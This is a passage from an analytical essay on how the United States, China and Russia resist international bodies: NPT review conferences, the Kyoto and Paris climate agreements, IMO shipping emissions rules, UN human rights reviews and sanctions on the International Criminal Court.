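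The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which had been under IAEA inspection. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

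Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that all three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. Viet agreed that Iran was a very important reason but said there were difficulties with other sections. The negotiators had already dropped a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so Iran could block a document as easily as the United States could. The treaty stays in force without an agreed document, so these failures damage its standing more than its legal effect.

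On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five nuclear-weapon states have held such a dialogue since 2010 without concrete results on disarmament. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate. By December no talks on limits had begun.

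## Climate agreements and who sets the obligations

Climate negotiators have tried two ways of setting emissions targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries bargained with one another over legally binding targets. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto, which fits the idea that great powers mainly resist obligations that other countries help to set. But it has also left Paris twice, even though it chose its own target there.

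Both agreements rest on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, which asks its members to limit emissions but sets no binding targets. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The members have never agreed on a voting rule for important decisions, so they decide by consensus, and any member can usually block a text. At Doha in 2012, however, the chairman declared a package adopted while Russia was trying to object.

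### The Kyoto Protocol and the Byrd–Hagel resolution

In April 1995 the convention's members agreed in Berlin to negotiate new limits for industrial countries and to exempt developing countries from any new commitments. The exemption covered 129 countries, including China, India and South Korea. In July 1996 the Clinton administration called for the industrial countries' limits to be legally binding.

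Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, then proposed a resolution with two conditions. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a climate agreement that limited industrial countries' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. Nor should it sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that the resolution passed 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997, with five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but the vote showed President Clinton that two-thirds of the Senate would not support the kind of treaty he was negotiating.

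The senators objected to the terms and named the changes that would satisfy them. They did not complain about foreign votes, inspectors or judges, so this was mainly a dispute over the rule. Fear of rivals' gains also played a part. In the resolution, the senators predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the industrial countries as early as 2015, and warned that unequal treatment would harm American jobs and trade.

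At Kyoto in December 1997 the United States agreed to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–12. The European Union accepted 8 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. Other countries had pressed the American delegation to go further than it wanted, but none could impose a figure on it. Clinton signed the protocol in November 1998 without having met the Senate's conditions. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* criticised him for this, and he never sent the protocol to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, citing the same two objections as the Senate, that it exempted countries such as China and India and that it would harm the American economy.

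Russia's decision to join shows how much the cost of compliance mattered. Russia had no more control over Kyoto than the United States did, but its target was only to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed. It could comply without doing anything and would have spare allowances to sell. It ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. American emissions were about 14 per cent above their 1990 level by 2000, so the United States would have needed large cuts or foreign allowances. China, which ratified in 2002, had no target.

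Kyoto acquired an enforcement body, which could find that a country had missed its target and deduct the excess emissions, plus 30 per cent, from its next allowance. No country could veto such a finding. But governments agreed the details in November 2001, eight months after Bush rejected the protocol, so this body can explain at most a small part of his decision.

### Copenhagen and the checking of China's emissions

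In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first targets. China had already promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. It had chosen that target itself, and anyone judging its progress would have to rely on Chinese energy and economic statistics. The United States wanted some form of outside checking, and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, said it would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries only if all major economies made their actions transparent. China refused outside verification of measures it paid for itself, saying this would infringe its sovereignty.

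On the last day of the Copenhagen climate conference, President Barack Obama and the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, worked out a compromise with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would check their own measures to limit emissions and report on them every two years. "International consultations and analysis" would follow, under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Full international verification would apply only to measures with foreign support. The conference "took note" of this Copenhagen Accord but did not adopt it, because several countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected.

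China's position fits the idea of sovereignty costs better than the Senate's does, because China accepted the number but resisted letting others judge its performance. But it may also have worried about what the checks would find. In 2015 Chinese statisticians revised figures for past coal consumption upwards, by as much as 17 per cent for some years. A government that distrusts its own figures has a reason to keep reviewers out even if it has no general objection to outside authority. China may also have seen verification as a first step towards binding targets for developing countries.

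### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated national targets with targets that each country sets for itself, called nationally determined contributions. Each country is legally required to submit a target, submit a new one every five years, report its emissions, and let experts review the report. It must also take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its target, but it does not break the agreement if it misses the target.

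| | Kyoto Protocol | Copenhagen Accord | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the targets | Industrial countries, by negotiation | Each country | Each country |
| Are the targets legally binding? | Yes | No | No |
| Developing countries | No targets | Voluntary measures | Targets of their own |
| Checking | Expert review | Mostly by each country, then consultations | Expert review |
| If a country misses its target | Deduction from its next allowance | Nothing | Nothing |

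The agreement describes the review as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and requires respect for national sovereignty, much as China had insisted in Copenhagen. A committee oversees compliance but cannot impose penalties.

On 12 December 2015, hours before the conference was due to adopt the Paris Agreement, American lawyers noticed that Article 4.4 of the final draft said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by undertaking emissions targets for their whole economies. The Americans had expected "should". John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not support the text with "shall" in it. An official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement.

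"Shall" would have legally required developed countries alone to adopt such targets, an arrangement the Senate had opposed in 1997. It would also have made joining without the Senate's consent very hard for Obama. When the Senate approved the 1992 convention, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would need that consent. With "should" in the text, the administration could argue that Paris mostly extended the reporting duties the Senate had accepted in 1992, and that the president could meet the remaining obligations under existing laws such as the Clean Air Act. Obama therefore joined by executive agreement. Many Republicans disputed his right to do so, but no court ruled on the question.

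### Leaving Paris and coming back

This way of joining also made it easy to leave. Obama's successor did not have to persuade the Senate to reverse a vote or Congress to repeal a law. The agreement also imposes no penalty on a country that withdraws. Its exit clause, reproduced in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), lets a country give notice once it has been a party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The three-year wait delayed President Trump in his first term but had run out by the time he returned to office. 21st Century Chronicle gives several of the dates in this table.

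| Date | American decision or its effect |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The United States signs |
| 3 September 2016 | Obama formally accepts the agreement |
| 4 November 2019 | Trump gives notice on the first day the agreement allows |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden accepts the agreement again |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
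| 27 January 2025 | Trump gives notice a second time |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

Senate approval might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement, since presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But approval would probably have shown broader political support, and a government that needed 67 Senate votes to rejoin might have thought longer before leaving.

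### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The stated reason was that they operated against American "national interests, security, economic prosperity, or sovereignty". The memorandum does not specify which of these grounds apply to each organisation.

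The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 66 bodies, roughly a quarter of which deal with climate, energy or nature. It puts the 1992 climate convention among the UN bodies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the scientific panel that two UN bodies set up in 1988, among the non-UN ones.

The memorandum defines withdrawal from a UN entity as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Many of the UN entities are offices or programmes with no treaty to leave, so the government can carry out the order by staying away and not paying. The scientific panel has no founding treaty either, but the convention has a formal withdrawal procedure. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations'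 *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 it was therefore still legally a member of the convention, although it was out of the Paris Agreement.

No other country has announced that it will leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief. The US withdrawal could last longer than its two withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to that agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 consent would still allow this, while others think the president would need a new Senate vote.

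A lack of control does not easily explain this decision. The United States could usually block the convention's decisions, and under Paris it had set its own target. It was even better protected in the scientific panel, which has no authority over anyone's emissions and whose member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. By leaving, the United States gives up its chance to object to those lines. Simon Stiell, the convention's executive secretary, argued in UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the United States had been instrumental in creating both the convention and Paris because they served its interests. The Trump administration clearly did not think they served those interests.

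### The dispute over shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, is a better test of control because a majority of its members could adopt a compulsory charge over American objections. The proposed Net-Zero Framework would require large ships to use progressively cleaner fuel from 2028. Ships that missed the standard would pay into a fund, part of which would reward cleaner ships. In April 2025 members approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions.

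The next step was formal adoption, which, according to ENGINE's *US rejects adoption of IMO's Net-Zero Framework*, takes two-thirds of the countries that belong to the relevant part of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Under the IMO's usual "tacit acceptance" procedure, an adopted amendment becomes binding unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. The United States has a small merchant fleet, so it could not block the amendment alone. It could have refused the amendment for itself, but its ships would probably still have had to comply in the ports of countries that accepted it.

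The United States pressured other members to reject the Net Zero Framework for international shipping. It walked out of the April talks and warned of "reciprocal measures". In August, four American cabinet secretaries rejected the plan in a joint statement (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). They called it a carbon tax "levied by an unaccountable UN organization" (Bloomberg Tax, *Trump Administration Slams UN Climate Framework as a Carbon Tax*, 2025) and said it would benefit China. Shortly before the October meeting, the administration said it was considering sanctions, visa restrictions, port fees and limits on port access for countries that supported the plan (Beveridge & Diamond, *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, 2025).

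On 17 October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision on the Net Zero Framework for a year. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that Saudi Arabia proposed the delay. Greece and Cyprus had supported the plan in April but abstained this time. The United States had no veto, but it and its partners needed only a simple majority to postpone the decision, and US threats probably helped them get it. Some governments may have had their own doubts about the plan, so we cannot tell from the vote how many changed sides out of fear.

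Countries at the October meeting also disagreed about how the plan would become binding. The shipping association BIMCO (2025) reports that many supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance, under which a government is bound only once it agrees. Others insisted on the usual tacit procedure, which binds a government that does nothing. The change would have left the emissions rules themselves intact but given national governments the final decision, as Lodge's reservations did for the League of Nations.

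But a different procedure would not have satisfied the United States. In March 2026 it asked the IMO to end work on the plan and argued against limits on any type of fuel, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The draft still survived the spring session unchanged. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September observers thought at least two-thirds of countries supported a central system of charges and rewards.

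When members met again in London, they postponed the decision again. They did not hold the special session scheduled for 4 December to adopt the rules, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Talks are to resume in April and October 2027. No charge can begin before 2029, according to The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*. The American delegation had proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter.

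cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) reports a State Department spokesman's claim that the United States had prevented a global charge and would never let international organisations dictate how American companies do business. He may have meant it. But the administration objected to the charge, to the limits on fuel and to the IMO's authority all at once, and nobody has offered it a scheme that contains only one of these.

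### Collapse in Antalya

The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. The United States sent nobody for the second year in a row, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*, so the deadlock was between other countries. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reports that Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, while the European Union and many vulnerable countries refused a text without one. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* gives an account from sources in the Turkish conference presidency that is less favourable to the European Union. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the European Union then objected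 to provisions on trade.

The conference settled 36 other agenda items, including rules for carbon markets, and the existing agreements remain in force. In *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* in The Straits Times, James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean delegations, blamed the failure partly on the absence of a major power willing to bring the sides together. The United States had sometimes played that role, so its absence may have mattered even though it blocked nothing.

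### Control against cost, party and fossil fuels

Cost explains the American refusal of Kyoto well, but it explains the departures from Paris less well, because the United States could have set itself an easier target and stayed. In 2017 Trump also complained about payments to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, but those payments were voluntary and he could stop them without leaving.

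Party politics fits the Paris record much better. Democratic presidents joined and rejoined the agreement, and a Republican president left it both times, while its main rules stayed the same. Party cannot explain Kyoto, since no senator of either party voted against the 1997 resolution and ProPublica's *S.RES.98* counts 20 Democrats among its cosponsors. The resolution also covered later climate agreements, but *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* points out that it does not seem to have played any part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in Paris. This is surprising because Paris largely met the Senate's first condition by asking China and India for targets too. If unequal treatment had still been the main objection, Republicans should have found Paris easier to accept than Kyoto.

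Fossil-fuel interests also explain a good deal, particularly at the IMO, where the United States was on the same side as Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. They are a weaker explanation for the US decision to leave the convention. Saudi Arabia and Russia depend more on oil and gas than the United States does, and both have stayed in, so they could oppose wording they disliked at the Antalya talks. A government that only wanted to protect its oil companies would do better to stay in and obstruct. Exporters do not all behave alike either, since Norway rejected the Antalya draft for weakening earlier commitments.

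Concern about control shows most clearly in the drafting of climate agreements. American negotiators would not accept the binding word "shall", and Chinese negotiators would not accept intrusive checks. Both sides got most of what they wanted, and both countries joined the Paris Agreement. Whether the United States then stayed in it depended mainly on who was president. The United States does sometimes accept binding environmental targets, notably under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

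### What China's membership shows

China has never left the convention, Kyoto or Paris, but none of them has required it to accept a target that others set. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. He did not say how high the peak would be. Many analysts thought the target too weak, but no other government could reject it. China therefore gets a voice in the negotiations and a reputation for reliability while giving up little sovereignty. It has accepted somewhat more outside scrutiny since 2009, because it now has to submit regular reports for expert review, although it keeps some flexibility as a developing country.

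China's behaviour in Antalya is similarly weak evidence. According to 1news.az's *Antalya deadlock*, China accepted the final draft despite reservations, but that draft would not have bound it to any particular cut.

The shipping talks required more of China, because a majority of other countries could adopt a charge that Chinese shipowners would have to pay. China voted for the draft in April 2025 and still openly supported it shortly before the October meeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It then voted for the delay, and in September 2026 it proposed its own version with reward payments, which reportedly received broad support. China thus seems willing to negotiate a binding global rule when it has a large part in writing it. It also builds more ships than any other country, so it could profit from a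 rule that makes shipowners replace their fleets.

None of this shows how China would respond if an outside body found that it had missed a climate target and told it to do more. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot test this, because it is not allowed to judge the content of a country's target or penalise a country for missing it.

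## Human rights bodies and outside judgement of a state's conduct

Human rights bodies, unlike the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, exist to judge how governments behave, mostly towards their own people. Their authority varies. Expert committees read governments' reports and publish opinions, political reviews let other governments ask questions and make recommendations, and courts give binding decisions. If sovereignty costs drive resistance, great powers should tolerate the committees, complain about the reviews and fight the courts. They mostly do, but since 2025 the United States has refused even a review whose recommendations it could ignore.

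### Reporting to a committee

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects free speech, fair trials and other liberties. Member states report to the Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, which questions their officials and publishes its conclusions. The committee cannot force states to act on them. *Will International Institutions Fail Again?* (Stephen, 2018) describes the UN's monitoring bodies as overworked and able only to urge states to comply.

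President Jimmy Carter signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1977, and the Senate approved it in 1992 with five reservations. The United States kept the right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of 18, which the Covenant forbids. It refused to ban war propaganda and hate speech, because the Constitution protects most such speech. It accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as the Constitution already prohibited such treatment. The other two reservations concerned penalties reduced after an offence and the treatment of young offenders.

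The Senate also declared that the Covenant's main articles were not "self-executing", which means that American courts cannot apply them until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress passed no such law, because the government said existing American law was enough. A prisoner therefore cannot win a case in an American court just by showing that a prison has violated the Covenant. He also cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee, because the United States has not joined the separate protocol that allows individual complaints.

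In 1995 the committee concluded that the American conditions, taken together, seemed designed to ensure that the United States accepted only what was already its law. It also found two of the reservations, on executing young offenders and on cruel treatment, incompatible with the Covenant's purpose. The United States had already disputed the committee's claim to have the power to decide which reservations were valid, and Britain and France did the same later that year. In 2005 the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed by minors because it violated the US Constitution, so the United States came to follow the rule on the authority of its own judges.

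Defenders of the American practice of attaching reservations to human rights treaties argue that a government should say in advance which obligations it will not carry out. They have a point, because a state can join a treaty without complying with it, as North Korea has done with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights since 1981. But the United States has also declared that the Covenant cannot be enforced directly in American courts, and this declaration applies even to the rights that it fully accepts. Honesty about disagreements therefore cannot explain the declaration, and a more likely explanation is that the United States wants to keep the final decision at home.

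China signed the Covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it, though it reports to committees under several other treaties. When it joined the Convention against Torture in 1988, it refused to let that treaty's committee open investigations on its own initiative. The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973 and accepted individual complaints in 1991, and Russia has not withdrawn from either commitment. Moravcsik's explanation, which depends on a conservative minority blocking treaties in a stable democracy, does not apply to China. All three countries accept a committee's opinions more easily than any means of enforcing them.

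### Review by other governments

The UN Human Rights Council consists of 47 governments, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms. No member has a veto. The Council can debate abuses, appoint investigators and criticise a country, but it cannot punish anyone. It also runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question every UN member about its human rights record once every four to five years.

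American membership of the UN Human Rights Council has changed with the president. The United States stayed out under George W. Bush when the Council began work in 2006, joined under Obama in 2009, left under Trump in 2018 and returned under Biden in 2022. Trump ordered another withdrawal in February 2025, although the American term had ended a few weeks earlier.

The periodic review covers all UN members, whether or not they sit on the Council. The United States went through it in 2010, 2015 and 2020, according to Xinhua's *UN urges U.S. to re-engage in human rights review process after no-show* (2025). The last of these reviews took place in Trump's first term, two years after he had left the Council. But on 7 November 2025 the American delegation did not appear. TRT World's *US becomes second country, after Israel, to boycott mandatory rights review* reports a State Department spokesperson's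 reply that the United States would "not be lectured" by Council members such as Venezuela, China or Sudan. (Venezuela's term had ended in 2022.)

The Council set a new date, 10 November 2026, and the United States stayed away again. This time the State Department said it did not recognise the Council's authority, according to The Insider's *США стали первым государством, полностью отказавшимся от проверки в ООН* (2026). No country had missed its review twice before. Israel missed its review in early 2013 but appeared ten months later. The Council has offered the United States a third date in January 2027, RTTNews' *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that the lack of a penalty will encourage other governments to treat the review as optional.

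A wish to protect sovereignty does not explain these absences well, because the review had the same powers in 2020, when Trump's government attended. The administration may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, since the agenda included deportation flights and the death penalty. It had also become more hostile to the UN.

China has attended its reviews and worked to influence what happens at the Council. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Britain, Turkey, the United States and other countries then asked the Council to hold a debate on the region, one of the mildest steps it can take. On 6 October 2022 members rejected the request by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. It was only the second motion to fail in the Council's 16 years, according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects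 debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022). China could vote on its own case, but the motion would have failed even without its vote.

Reuters' *UN body rejects debate on China's rights record* reports that the Chinese ambassador, Chen Xu, warned developing countries that any of them could be the next target. DW quotes a Western diplomat as saying that countries always found it hard to vote against a permanent member of the Security Council, and that some had economic ties with China to consider. China's Security Council veto had no legal effect in Geneva, so China had to win enough votes. Some governments probably also agreed with China, since Stephen notes that India and many other democracies dislike resolutions that single out one country.

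China's attendance at its UN human rights reviews is weak evidence that it accepts outside judgement. At its January 2024 review, so many delegations asked to speak that each had about 45 seconds. Stephen writes that China and Russia have worked to cut spending on UN human rights programmes, and that China wants the UN to hold poor countries to lower standards than rich ones.

American complaints about the Council's membership have some substance. Governments with terrible records do win seats, and the Council has a permanent agenda item on Israel and the Palestinian territories but none on any other single country's conduct. The Xinjiang vote also shows that a powerful country can escape scrutiny there. But these complaints are a weaker reason to skip the periodic review, where every country faces the same procedure and any UN member, including America's allies, can speak. The United States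 also gave up its vote when it left the Council, where results can be close. The 2022 motion on Xinjiang was two votes short of a tie.

### The attempt to put the criminal court under the Security Council

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. According to *The Case For Supporting the International Criminal Court* (2018), both Congress and the Clinton administration supported such a court, if it had the right protections, before governments met in Rome in 1998 to write its founding statute. The United States had already backed temporary courts for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council set up and limited to crimes connected with those countries.

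The main protection the United States wanted from the International Criminal Court was Security Council control over its cases. An early draft by a UN legal commission would have barred the court from prosecuting any case arising from a situation the Council was dealing with, unless the Council gave permission. A single permanent member could then have kept a case out of court by vetoing the permission. Singapore proposed instead that the court could go ahead unless the Council asked it to stop, for twelve months at a time. The conference adopted a version of this rule. To stop a case, the United States therefore needs nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members, so a rival among them could keep a case against Americans going.

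The American delegation also insisted that the court should need the consent of a suspect's own government. Its leader, David Scheffer, warned in the final days of the negotiations that the United States would "actively oppose this Court" if it did not get its way on jurisdiction (Human Rights Watch, 1998). The delegates instead gave the court jurisdiction over crimes that a member's citizens commit anywhere and crimes that anyone commits on a member's territory. The Security Council can also refer other situations to it. Because Afghanistan joined the court in 2003, an American soldier accused of a war crime there falls within its jurisdiction, although the United States never joined.

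On 17 July 1998 the Rome conference adopted the Rome Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court Treaty* cites the court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states as the main reason the United States voted no. The United States also objected to a prosecutor who could open investigations without a request from a government or the Security Council. Nobody recorded how each delegation voted, so accounts of the seven opponents differ. ASIL's *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* lists the United States, China, Israel, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Yemen.

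Britain and France, which have vetoes in the Security Council, voted for the Rome Statute and joined the International Criminal Court. France initially used a clause that let it exempt its citizens from war crimes charges for up to seven years. Their decision suggests that a country with a veto elsewhere will sometimes accept a court it cannot block, although both have smaller forces abroad than the United States and so may have risked less by joining.

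### From the 2002 law to sanctions on the whole court

President Clinton signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000, the last possible day, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until American concerns about the court were resolved. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not join. In August President Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which bans most cooperation with the court and authorises the president to use all necessary means to free Americans the court detains. The Act also cut military aid to many of the court's members.

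The Bush administration asked governments to promise never to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court. More than a hundred signed these bilateral immunity agreements, some to keep American aid. The United States also vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia in June 2002, and two weeks later the Security Council asked the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member countries for a year. The Council renewed the request once, but in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, the United States lacked the votes to renew it again.

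The aid cuts hurt the United States too. American commanders complained that Latin American officers were going elsewhere for training, and Congress repealed the cuts in stages between 2006 and 2008. American policy had already softened by 2005, when the United States let the Security Council refer the Darfur region of Sudan to the court after securing an exemption for citizens of other non-members. In 2011 it voted to refer Libya.

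Sanctions began after the court's judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American soldiers and CIA officers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | The United States sanctions the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a colleague |
| April 2021 | President Biden lifts the sanctions |
| November 2024 | The court issues arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant |
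| February 2025 | Trump signs a new order and sanctions the prosecutor, Karim Khan |
| June–December 2025 | The United States sanctions eight judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| August 2026 | It sanctions the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | It sanctions the court as a whole |

The sanctions rest on Trump's *Executive Order 14203* (2025). It protects all Americans from the court unless the United States consents, and it also protects citizens of allied countries that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction. Allies are NATO members and countries, including Israel, that American law treats similarly. The United States can freeze the property of anyone who helps the court investigate a protected person, and Americans may not provide money, goods or services to those it sanctions. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk*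 (2026) explains that foreign banks and technology companies often cut off sanctioned people too, for fear of losing access to the American market.

The United States seems to be resisting the International Criminal Court (ICC) partly on behalf of its ally Israel, since the timing suggests that the warrants for the Israelis mattered most. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, says he is protecting Americans. But no case against an American was pending in August 2026, according to DW's *Why the US is going after the International Criminal Court* (2026), and the court had stopped giving priority to the American part of the Afghan investigation. The American Conservative's *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on Top ICC Officials* quotes Trump's remark about Rubio at a cabinet meeting in July 2026: "He's trying to defend Bibi and various other people." Americans may still have reason to worry about future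 cases, since DW also reports that a former ICC prosecutor described American strikes on alleged drug smugglers as potential crimes against humanity.

The US sanctions of October 2026 allow companies to keep the International Criminal Court running for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants the court's powers limited to citizens of member countries by then. Members could hardly change the court's statute that fast. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites an estimate that they could not vote on an amendment before December 2027. Seven-eighths of the members, about 110 of the present 125, would then have to ratify it. The United States might accept a smaller concession, but diplomats expected no agreement on reforms at the members' annual meeting, which opened on 30 November.

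The International Criminal Court has prepared for a long dispute. It replaced Microsoft software with open-source programs and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries in advance. JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) reports that Canada, Japan and six European countries, all American allies, issued a joint statement supporting the court. But banking remains a serious problem. Seven countries also decided to leave the court in the year to November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) names them as Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan, and says that American pressure cannot explain all of the departures.

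### Russia and two courts

Russia signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in 2000. In November 2016 it said it would not join the court, two days after the prosecutor's office had described Russia's takeover of Crimea as an armed conflict with Ukraine. On 17 March 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Within days Russia opened criminal cases against the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and three of its judges. Russia later made it a crime to help international bodies it does not belong to, and in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight judges to prison in their absence.

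The warrant has limited Putin's travel. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa, an ICC member, in August 2023. But Mongolia received him in 2024, and Tajikistan twice failed to arrest him before it gave notice of withdrawal from the court on 20 November 2026. According to diplomats cited by Infokava, Russia and the United States are both pressing members to leave. When Washington sanctioned Akane, Russia was the only other country that had done so (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*).

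China has less to fear from the court. In 2020 the prosecutor's office declined to investigate the treatment of the Uyghurs because most of the alleged crimes had taken place in China, which is not a member. Even so, Xi joined Trump and Putin in a declaration at Shenzhen in November 2026. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in Global Times, called state consent and officials' immunity "of paramount importance" and said that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The declaration did not change the law, but it showed that three rivals with very different governments agreed on this point.

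Russia once accepted the authority of a human rights court it did not control, hoping to be treated as a normal European country. It joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European countries, in 1996 and came under the European Court of Human Rights two years later. Anyone in Russia could bring a case after exhausting their options in the Russian courts, the judgments were binding, and Russia had no veto. For years it usually paid compensation to individuals who won, but it seldom changed the laws or practices that had caused the violations.

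Russia became less willing to accept judgments from the European Court of Human Rights as they became more expensive and its relations with Europe worsened. In 2014 the court awarded about €1.9 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up, and Russia never paid. A 2015 law allowed Russia's Constitutional Court to block judgments that conflicted with the constitution. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council of Europe suspended it. Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 15 March, and the Council expelled it the next day. More than 17,000 cases against Russia were pending when it left the court's jurisdiction that September.

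| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified with five reservations | Signed, not ratified | Ratified, accepts individual complaints |
| Latest periodic review | Absent in 2025 and 2026 | Attended in 2024 | Attended in 2023 |
| International Criminal Court | Sanctions on its staff and the court itself | Never signed | Criminal cases against its officials |

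### Nicaragua and the South China Sea

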